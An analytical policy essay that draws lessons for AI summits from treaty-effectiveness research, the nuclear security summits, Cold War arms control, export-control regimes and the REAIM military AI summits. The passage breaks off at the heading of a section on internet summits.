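People who complain that a communiqué is not binding usually assume that a treaty would achieve more. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Unlike the Toronto scores, these studies tried to estimate what difference a treaty had made.

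Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The team found no measurable benefit overall in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, explains that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. Child labour fell in association with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

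Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. A treaty could therefore pass the obligation test by requiring regular reporting and still have no effect.

Adding sanctions to a weak treaty might not make it work. Governments may accept sanctions only when they already expect to comply, and those that expect to fail may refuse to join. The studies also cover very few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties that appear to have failed may not have been studied well enough. Trade treaties may also succeed for reasons that are hard to copy, since a country that breaks one can lose access to valuable markets.

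The timing of the effects is more encouraging for summits. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or the date it took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than its legal force does. If they are right, a summit might achieve some of the same effect without a treaty. But the pattern may also arise because governments sign treaties when they are already changing course. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because each extra country needs its own concessions.

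Hoffman and colleagues' results undermine the assumption that summit promises fall short because they lack legal force. Outside trade and finance, a treaty that nobody can enforce has no proven advantage over a communiqué. But the study did not compare treaties with communiqués, so it can't show that a communiqué works as well.

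## What did the nuclear security summits leave behind?

Between 2010 and 2016, the leaders of about fifty countries held four summits on keeping the ingredients of a nuclear bomb away from terrorists. No treaty obliged them to attend or promise anything, but many offered to give up uranium or plutonium. Others could check whether they had done so, which makes the nuclear security summits a better test of voluntary pledges than most G7 meetings. They are also a close precedent for the AI summits, since one leader started the series, the hosts chose the guests, and there was no treaty or permanent staff. Unlike the AI series, the nuclear summits had a planned end, and the leaders used the last one, in 2016, to hand their work to other bodies.

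### Why the subject needed leaders

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed the first summit and a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. No terrorist group could build the industrial plant needed to produce either, so the surest defence against nuclear terrorism is to guard or remove the material that already exists. But governments had spread the material widely, for example by supplying research reactors to universities, and at one point more than 50 countries held some.

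Experts already knew how to secure nuclear material. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2026) thinking that governments lacked the political will to take "hard and often expensive decisions". *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016) adds that other leaders came partly because Obama was unusually popular abroad in 2009 and they wanted to be seen with him. A discussion of nuclear security was the "cover charge".

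Forty-seven countries came to the first summit, in Washington in April 2010. Seoul hosted the second in 2012, The Hague the third in 2014 and Washington the last in 2016. The participants held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material.

### House gifts and gift baskets

The communiqués needed everyone's consent and were weak as a result. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes their contents as "voluntary, caveated recommendations". In 2016 American officials wanted the communiqué to state that leaders cannot delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. After negotiations with the other governments, the text read only, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility".

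The organisers got round the problem by asking each government to bring its own promise, which they called a "house gift". The White House's *Highlights of the National Commitments made at the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) lists a Belgian offer of $300,000 to the nuclear security fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and advises on their protection. Ukraine promised to give up enough uranium for four bombs. American embassies and senior officials had lobbied for many of the gifts beforehand, often with an offer of technical help.

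From 2012, groups of governments also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets". Only the countries that signed a basket had to agree to it, so others could not weaken it. In the most ambitious one, 35 countries promised in 2014 to invite foreign experts to review their security and to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines into their own regulations, which could make the guidelines legally binding in those countries. China, India and Jordan had joined by the end of the 2016 summit.

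Governments could also leave the hardest subjects out of the baskets. About 83 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, proposed a basket in which the owners of this material would affirm that securing it was important and describe what they were doing to secure it. Several owners refused to sign even that, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016).

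Tobey, a senior official in the American nuclear security programme until 2009, argues that nuclear security suited voluntary promises unusually well. A country that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if its neighbours do nothing, but in arms control or trade, a government that acts alone may lose ground to its rivals. The success of house gifts is therefore weaker evidence that voluntary promises would work where governments fear that others will benefit from their restraint.

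Governments were also expected to report at each summit on what they had done since the last one, which gave leaders a reason to finish something in time. All 53 countries that ever took part filed at least one report. But governments had rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit, so each chose what to include.

### What the pledges achieved

*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives a total of about 350, with over 260 at the first three summits and nearly 90 at the last. The two counts must have used different definitions, and neither is a good measure of success, because a training course counts as much as removing enough uranium for a bomb.

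According to the White House, governments had carried out over three-quarters of their first 260 promises by 2016. But the White House was judging a project it had organised, and governments had chosen promises they expected to keep. Kutchesfahani and colleagues relied mainly on governments' own progress reports, and did not measure how far each country had carried out the "gift baskets" (joint commitments) it signed.

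The removal of nuclear material is better evidence of what the summits achieved. During the summit years, governments removed or diluted material at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, which the White House estimated was enough for over 150 weapons. Tobey puts the amount moved to secure storage at more than three tonnes. This was only about 1 per cent of the world's civilian stock, but tonnage is a poor measure of the danger because terrorists need only enough for one bomb and would look for it at a badly guarded site.

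*Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that fifteen countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a larger fall in the number of countries with such material, from more than 50 to 22. But the higher number is a historical peak from before the summits, and the summits can account for only about half of the fall.

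Some of this would have happened anyway. American programmes had already removed nearly two tonnes by the end of 2008, and many more projects needed only final approval when Obama called the first summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their highly enriched uranium between 2010 and 2017, and five of them never attended a summit. The conversion of research reactors to safer fuel slowed down. Operators converted nine between 2009 and 2014, half as many as in the previous five years, although some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert.

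The timing of the removals suggests that the summits made a difference. Ukraine and Mexico both got rid of their last highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Argentina announced at the 2016 summit that it had dealt with its remaining stock. Japan promised in 2014 to clear out one of its research facilities and had shipped more than 500 kilograms abroad by the next summit, the largest removal of the series. Governments seem to have hurried to finish before their leaders met, which Tobey says was the purpose of the deadlines.

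The summits therefore pass the effect test. They probably sped up many removals of nuclear material that were already planned and led some governments to agree to others. They also helped bring a stronger treaty on protecting such material into force in May 2016.

### The handover

By 2016 leaders had grown tired of the subject. Belgium's sherpa, who had prepared four summits for four different leaders, compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." The leaders divided the work among existing bodies and set up an informal group of officials to watch over it, rather than creating a new organisation.

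Action plans covered five bodies: the United Nations, the IAEA, the police organisation Interpol and two voluntary groups of states, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. A summit of some fifty countries couldn't give orders to an agency with about 170 members, so the plans' 137 commitments set out what the participants would do as members of each body, such as give money, support regular ministerial meetings or help other countries write laws.

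The founding statement of the officials' group, the Nuclear Security Contact Group, is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016). Forty countries, Interpol and the United Nations agreed to appoint suitably senior officials to meet once a year alongside the IAEA's general conference. The officials would assess whether governments had kept their summit pledges, and could recommend another summit. Any country that shared the group's aims could join. The group had no secretariat, and its members took turns leading it, beginning with Canada. Tobey thought it could become one of the summits' most important lasting achievements if senior American diplomats paid attention to it.

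Governments also turned eleven of the gift baskets into IAEA information circulars, which the agency sends to all its members at a government's request. This let countries that had never been invited to a summit sign up to the same promises.

### After the leaders stopped meeting

Neakrase found that only two countries had eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016. NTI's *What the data shows* (2026) lists 22 countries that hold some, the same number as in 2018. It also estimates that Russia has produced four tonnes of new material since 2023, more than the summits removed in six years.

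NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries mainly on their laws, regulations and international commitments, shows a similar loss of momentum. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate 2020) reports that scores improved substantially between 2012 and 2018, but that progress then slowed. NTI reported that in 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first decline in the index's history.

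The end of the summits is only part of the explanation. NTI had already noticed a slowdown between 2014 and 2016, while leaders were still meeting. The easiest projects were finished by then, and the Obama administration itself proposed a 24 per cent cut in American funding for nuclear security cooperation just before the last summit. The 2026 scores are even weaker evidence about the summits. The United States lost ten points, the largest drop for any country between editions, which NTI (2026) attributes mainly to threats to the independence of the country's nuclear regulator. Russia lost seven. These declines matter greatly because the two countries hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material, but ten of the 22 countries with such material improved and only eight got worse.

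The contact group had trouble keeping senior officials involved and went dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Neakrase. Holgate (2025) called it "moribund" in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, a paper for NTI. The group therefore fails the continuation test. The summits themselves never fully faced that test, because Obama was in office for all four and no successor had to decide whether to continue them.

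The table shows what became of the five bodies with action plans, based on Holgate's 2025 paper and, for Interpol, on Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

| Body | Work on nuclear security | Latest known condition |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Oversees a Security Council resolution that obliges all states to secure their material | Resolution extended to 2032, but disputes among the permanent members hamper its expert committee |
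| IAEA | Writes guidance, trains staff and reviews countries' security | Active, with less money and fewer donors |
| Interpol | Helps police forces to stop nuclear smuggling | Three relevant projects under way in 2018 |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Runs exercises and workshops for 88 member states | Suspended |
| Global Partnership | Matches donors with security projects | More concerned with chemical and biological threats |

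In the same paper, Holgate wrote that the action plans had lacked the hoped-for staying power, but a year later, in the *Foreign Service Journal*, called the strengthening of these bodies "a major legacy" of the summits. Summit pledges raised the status of the IAEA's nuclear security office and brought it more money. The Security Council extended its resolution for ten years in 2011, and the IAEA held its first ministerial meeting on nuclear security in 2013. These gains all came while leaders were still meeting, which helps reconcile the two judgements. Existing bodies gained from the summits, but the plan for officials to keep strengthening them afterwards largely failed.

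### Russia's exit

Russia, which owns the world's largest stock of nuclear material, stopped taking part in the summits before they ended. After the G8 suspended it over Crimea in 2014, Russia ended the nuclear security cooperation with the United States that had helped improve protection at 148 Russian weapons and material sites, and it boycotted the 2016 summit.

The Russian foreign ministry gave its own reasons, saying that the organisers had suppressed dissent, that the summits' political agenda was exhausted, and that the participants were interfering in the work of international organisations such as the IAEA. Obama's personal appeal had drawn leaders to the 2010 summit, but Tobey adds that the series was so closely identified with him that his bad relations with Vladimir Putin may have counted against it.

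The objection about interference made the handover awkward, because the summits' work was moving to bodies in which Russia had a seat. In an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Holgate wrote that progress was slow partly because Russia tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. According to Neakrase, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 deepened the divisions at the IAEA, and negotiations at its annual conferences became harder.

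*Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, published in 2018 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, argued that shared leadership could have prevented some of this. It cited the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia chaired together and in which Russia was still taking part. Joint leadership may have kept Russia involved for longer, but the initiative later stopped work because the two countries could no longer lead it together. Australia, Canada, Japan and others have since founded a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism.

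The war in Ukraine damaged cooperation with Russia on many subjects, so the summit format is hard to blame for the break. But American leadership of the summits probably made nuclear security a more obvious target.

### The countries that were not invited

American officials first planned a meeting of about 20 countries, small enough for a real discussion, but the list had grown to 47 by the first summit. Bulgaria wanted to come but was not invited. Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon were not invited until the second summit. CSIS argues that the result pleased few people. Ten-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken about eight hours, yet most of the world's governments were still left out.

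Excluding countries from the summits became a problem when the work moved to the IAEA, where those countries had a say. The agency held a ministerial meeting on nuclear security in December 2016, eight months after the last summit. According to CSIS, countries that had not attended the summits refused to build on their conclusions, and the ministers' statement was weak. Diplomats from summit countries learned to avoid mentioning the summits in their proposals. The information circulars were meant to bring in the countries outside the summits, but by 2018 few of them had signed.

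Holgate, who was the American ambassador to the agency at the time, disagreed in her essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues. She accepted that the summits' exclusivity had left resentment, but said the main arguments in December 2016 were among the countries that had been most active at the summits, which had disagreed for years about funding, disarmament and whether to discuss military material. Neither account is impartial or complete, since Holgate had helped to draw up the guest list and CSIS's article is based on interviews for an unfinished master's dissertation. Both could be right, because old disputes may have weakened the statement and resentment may have made it harder to use the summit texts as a starting point.

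Governments are still divided over nuclear security. In 2024 they failed for the first time to agree on a declaration at the IAEA's ministerial conference, although more than 70 countries backed a statement by the conference's two presidents. Holgate writes that countries will keep splitting into blocs over nuclear security as long as non-aligned countries see it as a favour to the West.

CSIS argues persuasively that the organisers could have limited the damage by inviting more countries. The most useful promises were in the gift baskets, which did not need everyone's consent, so a larger summit would have done little to weaken them. The communiqué might have been even blander, but easier negotiations in Vienna would have been worth it.

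### What survived without leaders

Countries reported less once their leaders no longer had to face one another at summits. According to Holgate, by 2023 only 24 of the 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had published anything about their progress in the previous two years. While the summits lasted, the system came close to meeting the obligation test despite its loose rules, because each government knew when it would next have to account for itself. Winning over reluctant countries also seems to have required leaders' involvement. China and India signed the 2014 basket on security guidelines at the 2016 summit, but diplomats had little success in persuading other important countries to sign at the ministerial meeting that December.

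The summits had no staff or money of their own, so any capacity they added is in other institutions. Countries set up more than twenty training and support centres while the summits were running. Most of the IAEA's nuclear security work still depends on voluntary contributions. In 2024 the agency carried out three expert reviews of countries' nuclear security, down from five or six a year before the pandemic.

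The IAEA's ministerial conferences have lasted better than the contact group. The agency held them in 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024, and the next is due in 2028. A permanent organisation runs them, so they do not depend on a government volunteering as host. They have also continued the use of gift baskets. Although governments could not agree on a declaration in 2024, groups of 25 or more governments endorsed two new joint statements on nuclear security and nuclear energy.

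Most of the eleven older circulars are dormant, but specialists still use three, according to Neakrase. Belgium and the United States lead work on threats from insiders, such as employees who might steal material, and a 2024 meeting on the subject drew participants from more than 50 countries. Britain leads cooperation on securing nuclear transport, and Norway on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. These groups resemble networks of officials more than summits, because each has a narrow subject and a government willing to organise the work.

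Even in these groups, governments meet more readily than they report. According to NTI, 22 countries signed the statement on highly enriched uranium, and it includes a form for declaring what they hold. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, checked 21 of the participating countries and found that only Australia and Norway had submitted the form.

Some of the former summit countries have nevertheless kept working on nuclear security. In 2026, NTI named twelve countries as the field's new driving force, among them Canada, Finland, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Ten of the twelve were founding members of the contact group, but they may simply have been the countries that cared most about nuclear security from the beginning. The other two, Ghana and Senegal, had never been invited to a summit.

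## Which arms control arrangements outlived the meetings that made them?

Export control lists have lasted better than treaties between leaders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for selling nuclear equipment, went thirteen years without a full meeting, but governments kept using its list. The treaty that followed the 1986 Reykjavik summit eliminated more than 2,600 missiles but lasted only 31 years. The Helsinki conference of 1975 grew into an organisation with permanent staff, which still exists but can do little when its members disagree.

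### Reykjavik and the treaties between leaders

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, supposedly to prepare for a larger summit in Washington. Within two days they were talking about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The leaders went home without a communiqué, and most newspapers reported a failure.

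But before the talks collapsed, the two sides had agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and Gorbachev had accepted in principle that American inspectors could work on Soviet soil. In February 1987 he stopped linking a deal on these missiles to the shield. That December the leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went further than the Reykjavik terms and banned every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

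The treaty easily passes the obligation and effect tests. Each country declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched crews destroy the missiles and made short-notice visits to former bases. Each side also kept a team outside the gates of one of the other's missile factories. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and neither would likely have done so alone.

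Reykjavik doesn't deserve all the credit, because talks on these missiles had been under way, with interruptions, since 1981. The leaders authorized concessions that no negotiator could have offered alone. The sequence fits Bayne's finding that G7 summits rarely solved a problem at the first attempt.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right under the treaty to inspect the other's sites. A joint commission for such disputes failed to settle this one. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because the treaty left China free to build the same missiles.

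New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in a similar way. The two governments signed it in 2010 and agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads each. In 2013 Russia rejected an American proposal to lower the limit to 1,000 (Davenport, 2024, *Nuclear Disarmament Summits*). The two countries extended the treaty in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while promising to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the United States ignored a Russian offer that both sides keep to those limits (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, 2026, *One Year In*). President Trump promised to negotiate a better treaty instead.

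An organisation with many members usually survives the departure of a powerful one, but a treaty between two countries ends when either leaves. Neither treaty had an independent staff that might have kept the inspections going or ruled on a complaint. The inspectors and the diplomats on the joint commissions all worked for the two governments.

### What the scientists contributed

Soviet and American scientists had been discussing arms control for almost thirty years before Reykjavik. In July 1957, 22 scientists and other scholars from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to talk about the dangers of nuclear weapons. They came as individuals, so they could try out an idea without committing their governments to it. The Pugwash conferences have continued ever since.

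The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that nuclear arms control was made possible by an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists worked out a theory of how to keep a nuclear peace. The theory held that if each side could still retaliate after being attacked, neither would gain by striking first. Missile defences were therefore dangerous, because a country that felt protected might be tempted to attack. Members of the group took jobs in the Kennedy administration and explained the theory to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash conferences and elsewhere. In Adler's account, this shared theory was the basis for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union severely limited their missile defences.

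The best evidence for the claim is the change in the Soviet position. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the argument against missile defences to Premier Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it and insisted that defending one's people was moral. Over the next five years, Soviet scientists who had heard the argument abroad repeated it to officials at home. The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972.

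The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so a deal to limit them would no longer lock it into second place. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and in 1969 the American system survived in the Senate by a single vote. Leaders therefore had good reasons to make a deal whether or not they believed the theory. A similar explanation exists for the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

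Adler's claim is therefore more convincing about what the governments agreed than about why they wanted an agreement. Without the experts' theory, it is hard to see why they would have chosen to limit defences, which seem the least threatening weapons. The experts could not protect the treaty later, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002 over the objections of many arms control specialists.

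Scientists also helped make inspections acceptable. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The sensors were running by July, three months before Reykjavik, and showed that American monitors could work in a secret area without doing harm. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who helped arrange the project, also advised Gorbachev. Soviet scientists had similar contacts with Americans under earlier leaders, but those leaders refused almost all inspections on Soviet territory. The contacts seem to have mattered once a leader willing to listen came to power.

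A lack of trust also limits what experts can share. A 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, compared how the United States cooperated with Russia and with China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information about its weapons. Governments that want to share methods for securing advanced AI systems could face the same problem.

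### The suppliers' quiet meetings

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven countries that sold nuclear technology began meeting secretly in London. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part, along with Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany. Each worried that if it demanded strict conditions from a buyer, a competitor would offer easier ones.

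Their solution was a common list of nuclear materials and equipment. A member would export anything on it only if the buyer accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the suppliers called it the "trigger list". The agency published the list and the rules in 1978, when the group had fifteen members. The members then stopped holding full meetings. They disagreed about whether to demand inspections of every nuclear site in a buyer's country, and developing countries accused them of running a cartel.

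The group did not meet in full again until March 1991. Under Vabulas and Snidal's ten-year rule for inactive groups, it might have counted as dead. But its members had written the list into their export laws or licensing rules, and their officials kept using it.

A summit promise usually depends on someone continuing to act on it, but a control list in national law stays in force until the government changes its law or rules, even if ministers lose interest or forget the meeting that produced it. Once an item is on the list, a company must apply for a licence to export it, and an official checks the application against the rules. Shipping it without a licence is a crime. Exporters bound by the rules also have a reason to want foreign competitors to face the same ones.

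A list becomes easier to evade if nobody updates it. The 1978 list covered equipment made specially for nuclear work, but during the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools, electronics and other industrial goods that could also help make a bomb. Western companies sold it many of these goods, often legally. Concern about such purchases was already growing when the Netherlands invited the group to The Hague in March 1991, just after the Gulf War. Over the following months, inspectors in Iraq found that its weapons programme was much larger than most governments had suspected. In 1992 the group adopted a second list, covering about 65 kinds of "dual-use" goods, and agreed to require inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites.

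The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members but still has no treaty or secretariat. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna handles the group's paperwork. The group has almost no capacity of its own and relies on its members' licensing officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors to enforce its rules.

Seven governments copied the method in 1987 for the Missile Technology Control Regime, which aims to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Vabulas and Snidal explain that its 35 members apply a common export policy to a detailed list of controlled items. The strictest controls cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Because the group is informal, members can publish the rules but keep confidential the intelligence they need to apply them, such as which company is secretly buying for a weapons programme.

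A related group extends informal cooperation to enforcement. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. The initiative has no legal status or headquarters, and each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. Even so, Vabulas and Snidal report that its membership has grown sevenfold and that it has organised significant seizures.

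The suppliers' lists have slowed but not stopped the spread of weapons. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold equipment for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea until 2003, partly by using workshops in countries outside the suppliers' group. Members also make exceptions for themselves and their partners. In 2008, after American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition, although the group had been founded in response to India's nuclear test. In 2020 the United States began treating some large drones as if they fell under the missile regime's looser rules, which made them easier to sell. Both groups decide by consensus, so Russia, a member of both, can block updates, though the old lists remain in force.

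Several of the works that Hatz reviews propose something similar for AI, with advanced chips in place of uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical goods that officials can list and customs officers can check, while a finished AI model is a file that people can copy. The proposals have drawn an old objection, that a club of rich suppliers would divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't. A control list can last for decades without the buyers' agreement, though they may continue to resent it.

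### From Helsinki to the OSCE

The Helsinki process included countries on both sides of the Cold War from the beginning. After two years of negotiation, the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. The Soviet Union got the recognition of Europe's post-war borders that it badly wanted, and Western governments got promises on human rights and contact between people in East and West. The signatories deliberately did not make the Final Act a treaty.

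The last part of the Helsinki Final Act committed its signatories to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to review what each had done. Long review meetings followed in Madrid and Vienna. Governments used these meetings to accuse one another of breaking particular promises, so the process came fairly close to passing the obligation test even though it had no binding rules. In 1976 a group of dissidents in Moscow also began using the text, documenting Soviet breaches of its human rights promises and sending the evidence abroad. The Soviet authorities imprisoned many of them, so the effect on Soviet behaviour was at first small and sometimes harmful, but similar groups appeared across Eastern Europe.

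The military promises became stricter over time. In 1975 governments agreed to give three weeks' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In September 1986 they agreed to give six weeks' notice of much smaller exercises and to allow foreign inspections that they could not refuse. Gorbachev had accepted inspections of Soviet military exercises a few weeks before he discussed missile inspections at Reykjavik.

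The conference hired staff only when the Cold War ended. At a summit in Paris in 1990, leaders set up a small secretariat in Prague, a centre for preventing conflict in Vienna and an office in Warsaw to help with elections. The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995 and now has 57 members. This fits Vabulas and Snidal's view that governments hire permanent staff when they have operations to run. For fifteen years the members had mainly wanted to talk, but then they needed people to observe elections and work in countries at risk of war.

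The OSCE passes the tests of continuation and capacity, but it depends on its members' consent for nearly everything. Its monitors had watched the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014 but had to leave in 2022 after Russia refused to extend their mandate. For several years after 2021, members also failed to agree on a new annual budget. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a permanent negotiating forum with 65 members, has an even worse record. By 2024 it had not negotiated an agreement for 28 years, according to Davenport, because it too requires consensus.

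### The summits on military AI

Ministers and officials were finishing the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, on the day New START expired. The Netherlands started the series in 2023, separately from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park later that year. Talks at the United Nations had concentrated on autonomous weapons, so the Netherlands wanted to discuss every military use of AI. It also wanted to bring in companies and researchers.

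About 2,000 people attended the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 80 states joined the ministers' meeting and 57 endorsed its "Call to Action". India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* gives the figures for the second summit. For the third, The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* gives the number at the close, and the later number comes from the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*.

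| Summit | States attending | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not | Did not |

Russia is not in the table because the hosts excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine. It has since called the series "destructive" and an attempt by a small group to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

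Support probably fell partly because the texts became more concrete. The Call to Action asked governments to do little more than keep talking and share good practice. The 2026 text, "Pathways to Action", contains 20 principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them. Tobey pointed out that nuclear security mostly avoids this dilemma.

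Relations with the United States mattered as well. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitated to sign statements it might oppose. Spain's list offers some support for this. It includes most of NATO's European members but not Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. The wording probably had little to do with the American refusal, because the United States had also suspended work on its own declaration on military AI. China had dropped out in 2024, before the text became so specific. Some countries moved the other way, such as Austria, which endorsed the third text but not the first.

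The military AI summits have so far continued, even though both Dutch ministers who hosted the first had left office by the second. After the third, in A Coruña, it was unclear whether anyone would host a fourth, but Kenya has since offered to do so in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The summits appear to have placed few, if any, obligations on governments. The 2026 text encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide what to reveal.

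The REAIM summits on military AI have not produced a standing body. The Dutch government announced a Global Commission in 2023 to work out how militaries could use AI responsibly. A Dutch think-tank, HCSS, supplied its secretariat and hosted its concluding meeting in 2025. The commission's final report made five main recommendations, including a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments left all three out of the A Coruña text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) suggests that governments did not want to pay for new platforms, and that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals.

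In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea calling for talks on military AI, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia had opposed it in committee. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States. Participants considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but agreed on little except that further talks would be useful, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

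Most governments in Geneva wanted a new UN process open to every state, and many thought it should obviously be a working group. Just Security expected some governments to wait until November, when a separate conference would decide the future of the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. That conference agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The conference works by consensus, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result.

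The closest thing to a permanent body is a research centre on AI, peace and security, which the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) opened in Geneva during the June talks. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it has advised successive hosts of the military AI summits, so it can carry knowledge from one summit to the next. The centre can also train officials and bring governments and companies together, but it cannot negotiate for governments.

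## What did the internet summits build?

Governments argued at a UN summit, held in two phases in 2003 and 2005, about who should control the internet. They could not agree, so they set up a discussion forum with no power to decide anything. It has met every year since 2006, and in December 2025 the United Nations made it permanent. Meanwhile, technical bodies that no summit created ran the network. A separate series of conferences on cyberspace, which Britain started in 2011, stopped after five meetings.

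### The quarrel over addresses

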